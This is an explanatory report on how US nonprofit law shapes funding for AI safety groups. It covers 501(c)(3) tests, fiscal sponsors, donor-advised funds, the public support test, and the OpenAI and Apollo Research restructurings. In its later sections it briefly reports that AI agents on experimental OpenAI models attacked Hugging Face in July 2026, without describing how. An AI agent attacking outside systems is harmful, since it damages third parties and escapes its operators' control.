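# Nonprofit structures in AI safety research: 501(c)(3) status, fiscal sponsorship, donation intermediaries and how to check the finances

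## How does donated money reach an AI safety researcher?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. AI companies and universities do part of this work, and small independent groups funded by gifts and grants do much of the rest. Some of these groups are US charities. Others are projects inside a larger charity that receives the money and employs the staff, and a few are ordinary companies. A group's legal structure determines who legally owns a donation and whether the donor can deduct it from taxable income. It also affects how much an outsider can learn about where the money went.

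### Nonprofit, tax-exempt and charitable

The terms "nonprofit", "tax-exempt" and "charity" belong to different bodies of law, and a group can be a nonprofit without being tax-exempt or a charity.

Nonprofit status comes from the states. The founders file papers with a state such as Delaware and get a corporation that typically has no shareholders. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) that a nonprofit generally may not distribute its assets to the people who control it. It may still pay salaries and finish the year with money left over. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) points out in *Frequently asked questions about applying for tax exemption* that forming a nonprofit under state law does not automatically exempt it from federal income tax.

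To be tax-exempt, an organisation must also fit one of the more than thirty categories in the federal tax code. Two matter most for AI safety groups. A 501(c)(3) organisation has charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes, and its donors may deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(4) organisation promotes social welfare and may lobby without a set limit, but its donors generally get no deduction.

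Charity is an older idea that judges developed in the common law, and it includes relieving poverty and advancing education or science. Every 501(c)(3) organisation must meet this common-law standard as well as the wording of the statute, so its purpose cannot be illegal or contrary to established public policy. Most Americans use "charity" to mean a 501(c)(3) organisation, and this looser usage does little harm.

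Ashgro, which provides a legal home for AI safety projects, is a Delaware nonprofit corporation, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3), and a public charity (a 501(c)(3) organisation not subject to the stricter rules for private foundations), according to its *FAQs*. Luthien, a small AI safety group, had nonprofit status only under state law. When its founders announced in early 2026 that they were turning it into a company, they were still waiting for the IRS to rule on whether gifts to it were deductible.

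A group can work while it waits for the IRS to decide. If it applies within 27 months of forming and the IRS approves, the IRS backdates the exemption to the day the group formed. According to *How to start a 501(c)3 nonprofit as quickly as possible*, a practical guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, a group can also take grants and set up payroll in the meantime. Luthien's founders had other reasons to convert, including a place in a start-up programme that admits only for-profit companies.

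### What a deduction is worth

Donors may subtract a deductible gift from their income before calculating the tax they owe. Section 170 of the tax code provides this deduction, while section 501(c)(3) covers the organisation's own exemption, so an organisation can be exempt from tax even if its donors can't deduct their gifts.

The tax a donor saves depends on their tax rate and on some new limits that took effect at the start of 2026, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026). Donors who itemise (list their deductions individually instead of taking the flat standard deduction) can now deduct only the part of their yearly giving that exceeds 0.5% of adjusted gross income. They save at most 35 cents per dollar deducted. A donor with an income of $1 million who gives $100,000 in cash to a public charity cannot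 deduct the first $5,000, but deducting the remaining $95,000 saves up to $33,250 in tax. A donor with an income of $200,000 who itemises and gives $1,000 over the year saves nothing, because the first $1,000 is not deductible at that income.

Only about 9% of filers itemised in 2022. For people who don't itemise, Congress created a smaller deduction, also starting in 2026, for up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple filing jointly. Someone in the 22% tax bracket who deducts the full $1,000 saves $220. The law firm Taft notes in *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA* that this deduction excludes gifts to donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes.

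The deduction saves most small donors a little money and large donors a lot. Donors who give long-held shares to a public charity save even more, because they can usually deduct the shares' full market value and owe no tax on the gain.

US taxpayers cannot deduct gifts to individuals, according to the IRS's summary *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. Gifts to most foreign organisations are not deductible either, because a qualifying charity [generally has to be organised under US law](). An American who gives directly to a British research group therefore usually gets no deduction, so a British group that wants American donors has good reason to find a US charity to receive their gifts.

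### Why many funders insist on a public charity

The tax code treats every 501(c)(3) organisation as a private foundation until it shows it is a public charity, usually by proving that its money comes from a broad range of donors. Private foundations face tighter rules. They tend to get their money from one or a few sources and to make grants instead of running programmes.

Under one of those rules, which directly affects AI safety funding, the IRS taxes a private foundation's grant to an organisation unless the recipient is a public charity or the foundation exercises "expenditure responsibility". According to the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*, the foundation must then make all reasonable efforts to see that the recipient spends the grant only on its stated purpose, obtain full reports from the recipient, and report in detail to the IRS. Some foundations do this, but they don't have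 to when the recipient is a public charity.

Ashgro tells prospective clients that some grantmakers, most often private foundations and donor-advised funds, will give only to public charities. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, observes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that various grantmakers fund only or mainly 501(c)(3) organisations. She sees this as some reason for individual donors who do not need a tax deduction to look at 501(c)(4) groups, which may be short of money as a result.

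### Following $1,000

Suppose a donor wants to give $1,000 to support one researcher's work. The table shows who owns the money at each step. It leaves out card companies and other payment processors because they transfer the gift but are not its recipients.

| Route | First owner after the donor | Later owners | Can the donor deduct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity that employs the researcher | The charity | The researcher, as salary | Yes, within the limits above |
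| Fiscal sponsor that houses the project | The sponsor | The researcher, as salary | Yes, within the limits above |
| Donation platform run by a charity | The platform charity | The charity the donor named, then the researcher | Usually |
| Donor-advised fund | The charity that runs the fund | The charity that receives the grant, then the researcher | Only if the donor itemises |
| Company with no exemption | The company | The researcher, as salary | No |
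| Direct gift to the researcher | The researcher | None | No |

METR is an example of the direct route. It employs its own researchers, and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page lists gifts to it as tax-deductible. METR owns the money once it accepts a gift, and its researchers are entitled to their wages but not to the donation itself.

A fiscal sponsor is a 501(c)(3) organisation that receives and controls money for a project that lacks its own tax exemption. Under the arrangement Ashgro generally offers, the project legally becomes part of Ashgro and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* quotes clients including the director of Timaeus, a research group. A donor who supported Timaeus through this arrangement would legally have made a gift to Ashgro. Some sponsors instead make grants to a project that remains a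 separate body, so the money changes hands once more before it is paid as salary.

With a donor-advised fund, making the gift and choosing the recipient are separate steps. The IRS explains that once the donor pays in, the charity that runs the fund has legal control of the money, and the donor can only give advice. In *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds*, the Council on Foundations describes this as an exchange in which the donor gives up ownership and control and receives the deduction. A platform charity likewise owns a gift made on its website until it passes the money on as a grant.

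Money often passes through more than one of these routes. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, a page compiled from tax returns, lists the grants that Ashgro received in 2024. They include $425,582 from Vanguard Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds, and $72,189 from the donation platform Every.org. Another $57,367 came from Manifold for Charity, the charity behind the funding site Manifund, for a training programme called AI Safety Camp. A donation made through Manifund for that programme would have passed through two charities before it funded any research. The public record lists Manifold for Charity as the source, not the original donor, and the law does not require charities to publish their donors' names.

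Money can also go to a company. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. This is a company whose charter states a public purpose alongside profit. The company raised money from investors and bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Tech Brew (2025) that a Delaware public benefit corporation is "still very much a for-profit corporation". Apollo expects philanthropy to keep funding part of its research, and a foundation can make such grants if it takes on expenditure responsibility. Individuals who give to the company get no tax deduction.

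An independent researcher can receive charitable money if a charity decides to fund them. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant round included $35,000 for John Wentworth to test a hypothesis about how AI systems form concepts. The fund pools donations, and its managers choose the recipients. If a donor had sent Wentworth the same money directly, the donor could not have deducted any of it. A donor's deduction is at risk if they give to a charity that has agreed simply to pass the money on, because that charity is a conduit with no real control over it.

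### Who watches the money

The organisation's own board is its closest overseer. Its directors have a legal duty to protect the charity's purpose, and they can replace managers or stop a programme. A project inside a fiscal sponsor is overseen by the sponsor's board. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives the example of a community garden housed by a larger foundation, whose board can change the garden's direction if the foundation dislikes it. Boards can also fail in their duties, and Chan Loui, speaking about OpenAI, wanted an outside body to check that the directors were doing their job.

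State attorneys general protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit, and two attorneys general examined its plan to restructure its for-profit business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for more than a year before issuing a statement of no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware had since served the company with an investigative subpoena. A research charity with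 ten employees is unlikely to face scrutiny on this scale, but state attorneys general have authority over it too.

The IRS decides whether an organisation qualifies for 501(c)(3) status and can revoke it. An organisation that loses the status owes income tax and can no longer receive tax-deductible gifts. Anyone may send the IRS a complaint about an exempt organisation, but confidentiality rules prevent the agency from revealing whether it followed up. The Congressional Research Service considers it very hard for an outsider to challenge an exemption in court.

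Outsiders can read a tax-exempt organisation's Form 990, the yearly public return that reports its finances, governance and pay. The surest way to find the right form is to search by employer identification number (EIN), a nine-digit federal tax number that an organisation needs to apply for exemption even if it has no employees. METR's EIN is 99-1219864.

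## How does an organisation get and keep 501(c)(3) status?

To be exempt under section 501(c)(3), an organisation must pass two tests, one on its founding documents and one on its activities. Both come from the Treasury Department's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety*, the regulation that interprets that section. Suppose four researchers want to found an institute that studies whether AI systems deceive their users, publishes its findings and trains newcomers to the field.

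### The founding documents

The organisational test concerns the institute's articles, the papers that create it under state law. The articles must limit its purposes to those in section 501(c)(3), such as science and education, and may not expressly allow it to do much else. The founders can pass the test by copying the statute's wording. If the articles instead gave the institute's purpose as making AI go well by any lawful means, they would probably fail, because an ordinary business could pursue that purpose too. Doing only charitable work would not make up for the wrong wording.

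The articles must also permanently dedicate the institute's assets to exempt purposes. If the institute closes, its money and computers must go to an exempt purpose or to a government for public use, never to its founders or members. According to the IRS's *Organizational test*, articles that name a particular recipient must require it to be a 501(c)(3) organisation when it receives the assets. State law sometimes dedicates the assets to exempt purposes even if the articles don't, but the IRS processes applications faster when the articles include this provision.

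Founders can get all this right by using a template, but some don't. In *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021), the IRS rejected a group that made software for researchers, partly because the group's articles did not limit it to exempt purposes.

### Activities and private gain

Under the operational test, the institute must engage primarily in activities that further its exempt purposes. Only an "insubstantial part" of its activities may serve other purposes, and the regulation does not define that part as a percentage. The institute may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office.

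The test also forbids private inurement, the flow of a charity's earnings or assets to its insiders. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025) gives excessive pay, above-market rent and interest-free loans as examples. Anyone who actually controls the charity is an insider, whatever their job title, so a founder who has left the board but still directs the spending could be one. The institute can pay its director a reasonable salary but can't give the director an interest-free loan for a house deposit.

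Private benefit is broader and includes gains to outsiders. The IRS tolerates a little of it, as long as it is incidental to the charitable work. In one example from the regulation, which could easily arise in AI safety, a charity's only activity is teaching a course owned by its president's company. The company sets the tuition, collects royalties and gets the rights to any new course materials if the licence ends. The charity fails the test even if the royalties are reasonable, because the whole arrangement serves the company. The institute's founders should therefore be cautious about licensing a training programme from a business that one of them owns.

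Training programmes can also benefit outsiders too much to qualify for 501(c)(3) status. The IRS guide cites *American Campaign Academy*, a 1989 Tax Court case about a school for campaign workers. The school lost because its training mainly benefited Republican candidates and party bodies, which employed its graduates. By analogy, a fellowship that trained researchers for a single AI company would have a weak case. Its case would be much stronger if its graduates went to universities, charities, government and several companies.

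### How AI safety work qualifies

AI safety work usually qualifies as scientific or educational, and an organisation needs only one exempt purpose.

Education includes training individuals and instructing the public. The institute may argue for a view, such as that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. A website of unsupported opinion would not qualify. A group also would not qualify if its main aim was something only legislation can achieve, such as a ban on superintelligent AI, and it campaigned for that aim.

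The regulation's definition of "scientific" includes "the carrying on of scientific research in the public interest". According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, this means the activity must be scientific, it must be research, and it must be in the public interest. Research meets the public-interest requirement if the organisation makes the results available to everyone on equal terms, does the work for the federal government or a state, or directs the research toward benefiting the public. The third option includes research to obtain scientific information that the organisation then publishes, so an institute that posts its papers online should easily meet the public-interest requirement.

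If the institute withheld a finding that would help people bypass a model's safeguards, it would lose its simplest argument that the research benefits the public. It could still argue this on other grounds, since the regulation only gives examples of research that benefits the public. A scientific organisation cannot qualify if it works only for its creators, unless they are 501(c)(3) organisations themselves. It also cannot qualify if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial share of the patents, copyrights or processes from its research without making them available to the public.

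The regulation excludes work "ordinarily carried on as an incident to commercial or industrial operations", such as the ordinary testing or inspection of products and the design of equipment. For groups that test AI models, this exclusion is the most important part of the definition.

### When an AI developer pays for the test

If a developer pays the institute $400,000 to find out whether an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks, the work could be scientific research or the ordinary product testing that the regulation excludes. The closest precedents come from medicine.

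In *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017), the IRS denied 501(c)(3) status to a group that wanted to research multiple sclerosis. About 80% of the group's activity consisted of drug trials for pharmaceutical companies, which controlled the study protocols, the data and the timing of publication. Its close ties to a related for-profit medical practice were also a problem. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported another case, in which a charity that did research for a corporate sponsor kept its exemption. The charity had published two papers on the results in publicly available journals, and the IRS saw no sign of unreasonable delay.

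A commercial sponsor may own the intellectual property from research it funds. Under IRS audit guidance, commercially sponsored research counts as being in the public interest if the organisation promptly publishes all the results, including all relevant information. An IRS ruling reproduced by Tax Notes applies the same publication test, but only to work that "otherwise qualifies as scientific research", so routine testing does not qualify even if the results are published.

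Medical testing can qualify when it does more than serve the manufacturer. UC Davis's *Clinical Trial/Drug Test Agreements* describes an IRS decision on trials whose patients needed the treatment. The trials helped drug companies meet regulatory requirements but also served patient care and added to scientific knowledge, so the IRS did not regard them as ordinary commercial testing.

On these precedents, the institute has a good case if it designs new experiments, controls its methods and can publish the full results promptly. Its case is weak if it runs a standard set of tests on each new model and sends the developer a confidential report. In *Determination Letter 202242010* (2022), the IRS denied exemption to an agricultural research facility that benefited the public but also provided confidential services to private industry. A contract that allows publication but lets the developer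 remove security-sensitive details falls between these two cases. The institute would be wise to get a lawyer's opinion before signing one, because IRS letters to individual applicants do not bind the agency in later cases.

"Testing for public safety" is a separate exempt purpose, which includes testing whether consumer products are safe for the general public. Section 170 does not list it among the purposes for which donors can deduct gifts, so it is a poor choice for a group that relies on donations, even though it seems to fit the work of AI evaluators.

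The institute would not necessarily lose its exemption if one contract failed the research test. The fee might count as unrelated business income, which is money from a regular business activity that does not further the exempt purpose. Spending the profit on charitable research does not make the income related. If the $400,000 contract cost $300,000 to carry out, the institute would owe about $21,000 on the $100,000 profit, at the 21% corporate rate. It would report the income on Form 990-T, which the IRS requires once unrelated business income exceeds $1,000. An organisation with several unrelated businesses must calculate each one's taxable income separately, according to the IRS's *Tax-Exempt Status for Your Organization* (2025).

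This tax does not apply to some research income, even if the work is unrelated to the exempt purpose. Baylor University (2022) lists research for the US government, and research by a university or hospital for anyone. The exclusion also covers organisations that mainly do fundamental research and make the results freely available. An independent evaluator may not fit any of these categories, because it is not a university and much of its work is applied. None of the categories covers ordinary testing.

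The greater danger is that unrelated contracts become substantial compared with the charitable work, because the IRS can then question the exemption itself. An institute that expects to get most of its income from confidential testing fees would probably do better as a company, or by moving the testing into a separate company.

### The application

The founders first incorporate under state law and get an employer identification number, then apply to the IRS. The full application, Form 1023, requires a detailed description of the group's planned activities. Small groups can use a shorter form, the 1023-EZ, if they have assets of no more than $250,000 and expect no more than $50,000 in gross receipts in the current year and each of the next two. Public charities that normally take in no more than $5,000 a year don't have to apply, though some do to reassure donors.

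| | Form 1023 | Form 1023-EZ |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $600 | $275 |
| Time within which the IRS decided 80% of applications, early 2026 | 191 days | 22 days, or 120 if the application needed further review |

The fees come from the IRS's *How much is the user fee for an exemption application?*, and applicants pay them online when they file. The waiting times may understate the delay a new applicant faces, because when the IRS posted them, it had not yet assigned Form 1023 applications that arrived after September 8, 2025. Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn’t recognized name change?* found the 191-day figure on the IRS site on January 26, 2026. It attributes the delays to staff losses and reports that an IRS lawyer told a court the agency had lost 40% of its attorneys.

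An applicant with a compelling reason can ask the IRS to review its application ahead of others. According to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, a pending grant qualifies as a reason if losing it would harm the group's ability to keep operating. Only groups that file the full form can make this request. If the IRS has not acted after 270 days, the applicant can ask a federal court to rule on its status, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

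If a group misses the 27-month deadline for backdating, its exemption normally starts on the day it applied. An institute that formed in January 2026 and applied in June 2028 would have no recognised exemption for its first two years and five months. A group must file annual returns while it waits for a decision, and tick a box on them to show that its application is pending.

### How an organisation loses its status

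An organisation automatically loses its 501(c)(3) status if it fails to file a required annual return or notice for three years in a row. For example, a group that uses the calendar year and filed nothing for 2023, 2024 and 2025 lost its exemption on May 15, 2026, the due date of the third return. The rule also applies to small groups that only have to file a short electronic notice, Form 990-N. The IRS must warn an organisation after two missed years.

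To get its status back, the organisation must apply again and pay the fee, even if it didn't originally have to apply. The IRS may restore the exemption retroactively if the organisation had reasonable cause for not filing. A donor who finds a lapsed exemption should therefore ask whether the organisation has applied for reinstatement. The lapse is evidence of poor administration, but it is not by itself evidence that money was misused.

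The IRS can also revoke an organisation's exemption for its conduct, mainly for private benefit or inurement, too much lobbying, any campaign activity or too much unrelated business. An organisation that fails to show broad public support becomes a private foundation but stays exempt.

The regulation gives the IRS some discretion over whether inurement ends an organisation's exemption, although the IRS guide describes any inurement as fatal. When insiders have received too much, the IRS considers how large the excess was relative to the organisation's charitable work, whether it happened repeatedly, and what the organisation did to prevent and correct it. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity loses its exemption after its chief executive diverts significant sums to personal expenses and some board members know but do nothing. Prompt action by the board counts most if it comes before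 the IRS discovers the problem. The person who received the excess can also owe separate penalty taxes.

### Why charitable assets cannot simply become private

A charity can sell almost anything it owns, including software, patents and shares in a company, but it must get a fair price and use the money for its charitable purpose. Giving valuable software to its founders' new company would break the rules on inurement and private benefit. Even if a charity gave up its federal exemption, state law would still require it to hold its existing assets for charitable purposes, and the state attorney general could enforce this.

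OpenAI has been the largest test of these rules in AI. The original nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and it later created a for-profit company that it controlled. The AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan* describes a December 2024 proposal under which the nonprofit would have sold its controlling shares to the for-profit side. Former employees and civil society groups objected. The Markup (2025) reported that California's attorney general asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

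A high price alone would not have justified OpenAI's nonprofit giving up control of the company, because that control was also a way to pursue its mission. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI meant all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the transaction. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October, the business became a public benefit corporation, and Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions.

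The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains most of the conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the foundation. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only that mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
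- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the foundation's board alone.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

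California's agreement also relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The foundation received about 26% of the company, plus rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that a new tax filing values these holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) attributes $140.2 billion of this to shares and $26.8 billion to the rights. The foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, a tiny fraction of its wealth, but it had begun the year with only about $14 million and did not complete the restructuring until late October.

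The deal kept a great deal of value in charitable hands, but it is much less clear whether it kept real control there. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, found that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. In September 2026, the foundation had met the requirement for another separate director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Another weakness of the agreement is that the foundation's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up.

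In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California then sued both OpenAI's foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it does not directly test the conditions on charitable assets.

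### An evaluator that became a company

The same rules applied to a much smaller group, Apollo Research, when it moved from its fiscal sponsor into a public benefit corporation. Its leaders could not simply take with them what charitable money had paid for. Apollo's supporters before the move included Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that recommended $2,178,700 for its general support.

The law required a fair price for any assets the company took over. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity sells a building for far less than it is worth to a company whose voting shares belong to the charity's chief executive. The sale gives the executive an excess benefit, and the charity keeps its exemption only because its board quickly dismisses the executive and tries to recover the money. Intellectual property can also be sold for too little and is harder to price, which is a good reason to hire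 an outside valuer, as Apollo did.

The nonprofit's remaining money also had to be used for charitable purposes. Apollo Research said it aimed to spend this money on the nonprofit's mission, for example on building up the field of AI evaluations, although it had not yet decided the nonprofit's future. Past donors got no shares in the company, because a gift to a charity does not buy ownership.

As a company, Apollo no longer has to show that its contracts are scientific research in the public interest. It has since announced a pilot in which six Apollo Research staff work inside OpenAI for four months. A charity could do similar work, but it would need to check its publication rights and tax position first. According to Luthien, Apollo reserved two board seats for independent directors who are meant to protect its mission. Charity law did not require those seats, and they do not replace the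 legal restrictions on a charity's assets.

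## What happens when most of the money comes from a few donors?

Suppose the four researchers' institute is tax-exempt and gets most of its money from one foundation. The IRS may then classify the institute as a private foundation too. It would stay exempt and donors could still deduct their gifts, but it would have to follow rules that Congress wrote mainly for rich families' grantmaking organizations.

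The IRS treats a 501(c)(3) as a private foundation by default, so the institute has to notify the IRS that it is a public charity, generally within 27 months of forming. Most groups do this on Form 1023. An independent institute usually has to count its donors, but an AI safety centre that is legally part of a university does not, because schools and churches are public charities by law, whoever funds them.

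### What foundation status costs

Private foundations face closer regulation because a small group often controls both the money and the organisation, which makes self-dealing easier, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress enforces most of the rules through special taxes.

Nearly every foundation pays a small tax of 1.39% on its net investment income, according to the IRS's *Tax on net investment income*. If the institute kept $5 million in reserve and earned 4% on it, it would owe $2,780 a year.

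The self-dealing rules are more of a nuisance. A public charity can rent an office from one of its directors at a fair price, but a private foundation generally can't, even if the rent is a bargain. Council on Foundations' *Private Foundation Excise Tax Rates* gives the initial tax as 10% for the insider, plus 5% for any manager who knew the deal was self-dealing. On rent of $60,000, the director would owe $6,000 and the manager $3,000. According to the IRS's *Private foundation excise taxes*, the agency can cancel the initial tax for breaking other foundation rules if there was reasonable cause and the foundation fixed the problem in time, but it can't do this for self-dealing.

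Foundations must also pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, or about $250,000 on the institute's $5 million. If they haven't done so by the end of the following year, they owe a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and eventually 100% of any amount still undistributed, according to the IRS's *Taxes on private foundation failure to distribute income*. This should not be a problem for a working research group, because money it spends on its own charitable research counts towards the 5%. The group might also qualify as a private operating foundation, which spends most of its income directly on its own programmes and is exempt from the payout tax, though most of the other foundation rules would still apply.

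Two further restrictions could force the institute to change its plans. A private foundation and its insiders together generally may not own more than 20% of a business, so the institute might be unable to move its commercial testing into a company it owned outright. A foundation also owes tax on any money it spends on lobbying, which for most purposes amounts to a ban. The IRS's *Taxable expenditures* includes an exception for discussing broad problems that legislators are considering, so the institute could publish a report on AI-assisted cyberattacks while Congress debated a bill on the subject, provided the report did not address the bill's merits.

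A private foundation files Form 990-PF instead of Form 990, and the public copy includes the names of large donors, which a public charity can withhold. But for most AI safety groups, I expect the bigger problem would be that other foundations are reluctant to fund an organisation whose spending they would have to supervise.

### How the public support test works

Most research charities avoid foundation status by passing a public support test, which the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) set out line by line. Schedule A is the part of the annual return where a charity shows why it counts as a public charity.

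The charity adds up its support for the current year and the four before it. Total support includes gifts, grants, investment income and profit from unrelated business, but not fees for work that furthers its exempt purpose. The charity passes if at least one third of the total is public support.

One donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Anything above that still counts toward the total, so it lowers the percentage that comes from the public. The charity must treat a donor, certain relatives and the companies they control as a single donor. Government grants and gifts from other publicly supported charities normally count in full.

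Suppose the institute has received $10 million over five years. The cap is then $200,000 per donor.

| Source | Amount given | Amount that counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| One private foundation | $7,000,000 | $200,000 |
| A charity that runs donor-advised funds | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Fifty individuals giving $20,000 each | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $3,200,000 |

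Public support is 32%, just short of one third. The institute would need about $194,000 more from small donors to reach one third, which is more than its $133,000 shortfall because new gifts also increase the total. Another $1 million from the foundation would lower the percentage to about 29%.

If all the other money counts in full, a single private foundation can provide up to about 68.7% of a charity's support before the charity's public support drops below one third. Seventeen unrelated donors who each gave at least 2% of the total would bring a charity to 34%, enough to pass the test even with no small gifts.

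### If the charity falls short of one third

A charity with at least 10% public support can still qualify as a public charity if the facts and circumstances show that the public supports it. It must run a continuous and genuine programme to raise money from the public, government or other public charities. The IRS also considers where the money comes from, whether the board represents broad public interests, and whether the charity serves the public directly. The charity explains on Schedule A why it qualifies.

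At 32%, the institute has a good chance of qualifying, since the further a charity is above 10%, the less it has to prove on the other points. It would help if the institute asked the public for money all year, had outsiders on its board and published its research. A group with 11% support and a board of the founder's friends would find it much harder to qualify. In both cases the result depends on a judgement that the IRS could later dispute, whereas a charity that reaches one third qualifies on the calculation alone.

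A charity can also leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation. This is a large, unexpected gift that comes from a disinterested donor, is attracted by the charity's public support, and would otherwise endanger the charity's status. If the institute's $7 million had been a bequest that met these conditions, the remaining $3 million would all count and public support would be 100%. A grant that a foundation renews every year would be unlikely to qualify.

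A charity that gets almost all its income from fees cannot pass the test described so far. It can instead try the test in section 509(a)(2), which counts fees as well as gifts. This may suit a training provider with many paying students, but it suits an AI evaluator less well, because only a limited amount from each customer counts and gifts from substantial contributors don't count.

### When the test applies

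The IRS lets a new public charity keep that status for its first five years, regardless of how much public support it receives. If the institute formed in January 2026 and uses the calendar year, this period lasts until the end of 2030. During that time, it ticks a box on Schedule A instead of reporting its public support percentage, though the IRS advises it to calculate the percentage privately.

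The return for 2031 covers support from 2027 to 2031. If the institute passes the public support test, it is a public charity for both 2031 and 2032. If it fails, it can keep its status for 2031 if it passes using its figures for 2026 to 2030. A charity that fails two years in a row becomes a private foundation from the start of the second year.

If the institute fails the public support test for both 2031 and 2032, it becomes a private foundation from January 1, 2032, but it can't finish the 2032 calculation until that year is over. By then it may have spent a year lobbying or renting from a director under the rules for public charities, when the rules for private foundations applied.

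Multi-year grants make the percentage harder to predict. Under accrual accounting, a charity records income when it becomes entitled to the money, so it reports most of a three-year grant in the year of the award. One big award can therefore lower the percentage for five years and then abruptly drop out of the calculation.

### The donor-advised fund loophole

In the example, the $2 million from the donor-advised fund charity counted in full, even though one person might have recommended all of it. Under the law, the donor is the charity that owns the money, and these charities usually have broad public support of their own. The IRS's *Notice 2017-73* (2017) confirms that their grants ordinarily count without limit. The exception is money that a donor earmarked for the recipient when giving it to the intermediary.

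If the foundation had put its $7 million into a donor-advised fund and recommended the same grants, the institute's public support would ordinarily have risen from 32% to 100%, even with no new donors.

In the 2017 notice, the IRS said it was considering a rule to stop this. The rule would have required a charity to treat the grant as coming from whoever put the money into the fund, and all anonymous gifts as coming from one person. If a single donor had funded the $2 million in the example, only $200,000 of it would have counted, and public support would have been 14%.

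That rule is not in force. The government dropped the project from its 2025-2026 plan, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *IRS and Treasury Release 2025-2026 Guidance Plan*, and the accounting firm EY (2025) found it unclear whether work on it would continue. The government published its next plan in September 2026. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) highlights projects from that plan, including guidance on some donor-advised fund arrangements, but none on the public support test.

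The money Ashgro received from Vanguard Charitable in 2024 would therefore ordinarily count in full on its Schedule A, no matter how many accounts it came from.

### What an outsider can learn from Schedule A

The public support percentage is on line 14 of Part II of Schedule A (Form 990), with the previous year's figure on the line below. If the box on line 13 is ticked, the charity is in its first five years and has not reported a percentage. METR became independent of its parent charity in late 2023, so its returns should still have the box ticked and no percentage.

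Line 5 is often more informative because it gives the total amount by which large donors exceeded the 2% cap. For the institute, that would be $6.8 million out of $10 million, so a reader could work out that donors over the cap gave at least $7 million. The reader could not tell whether the money came from one foundation or several, because the charity keeps the list of names in its own records.

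A low percentage is good evidence that a charity depends on a few large donors, but a high one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because of the donor-advised fund loophole. Colleagues also count as separate donors, so if the fifty individuals in the example all worked for the same AI company and had made their money from its shares, their gifts would still count in full.

### AI safety's few funders

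Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

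A very large grant can make it hard for a charity to pass the public support test. If a charity received $36 million from a private foundation within five years, it would need about $16.4 million from sources that count in full for public support to reach one third of its total support, and about $3.1 million to reach 10%. Few AI safety groups could raise $16.4 million from small donors.

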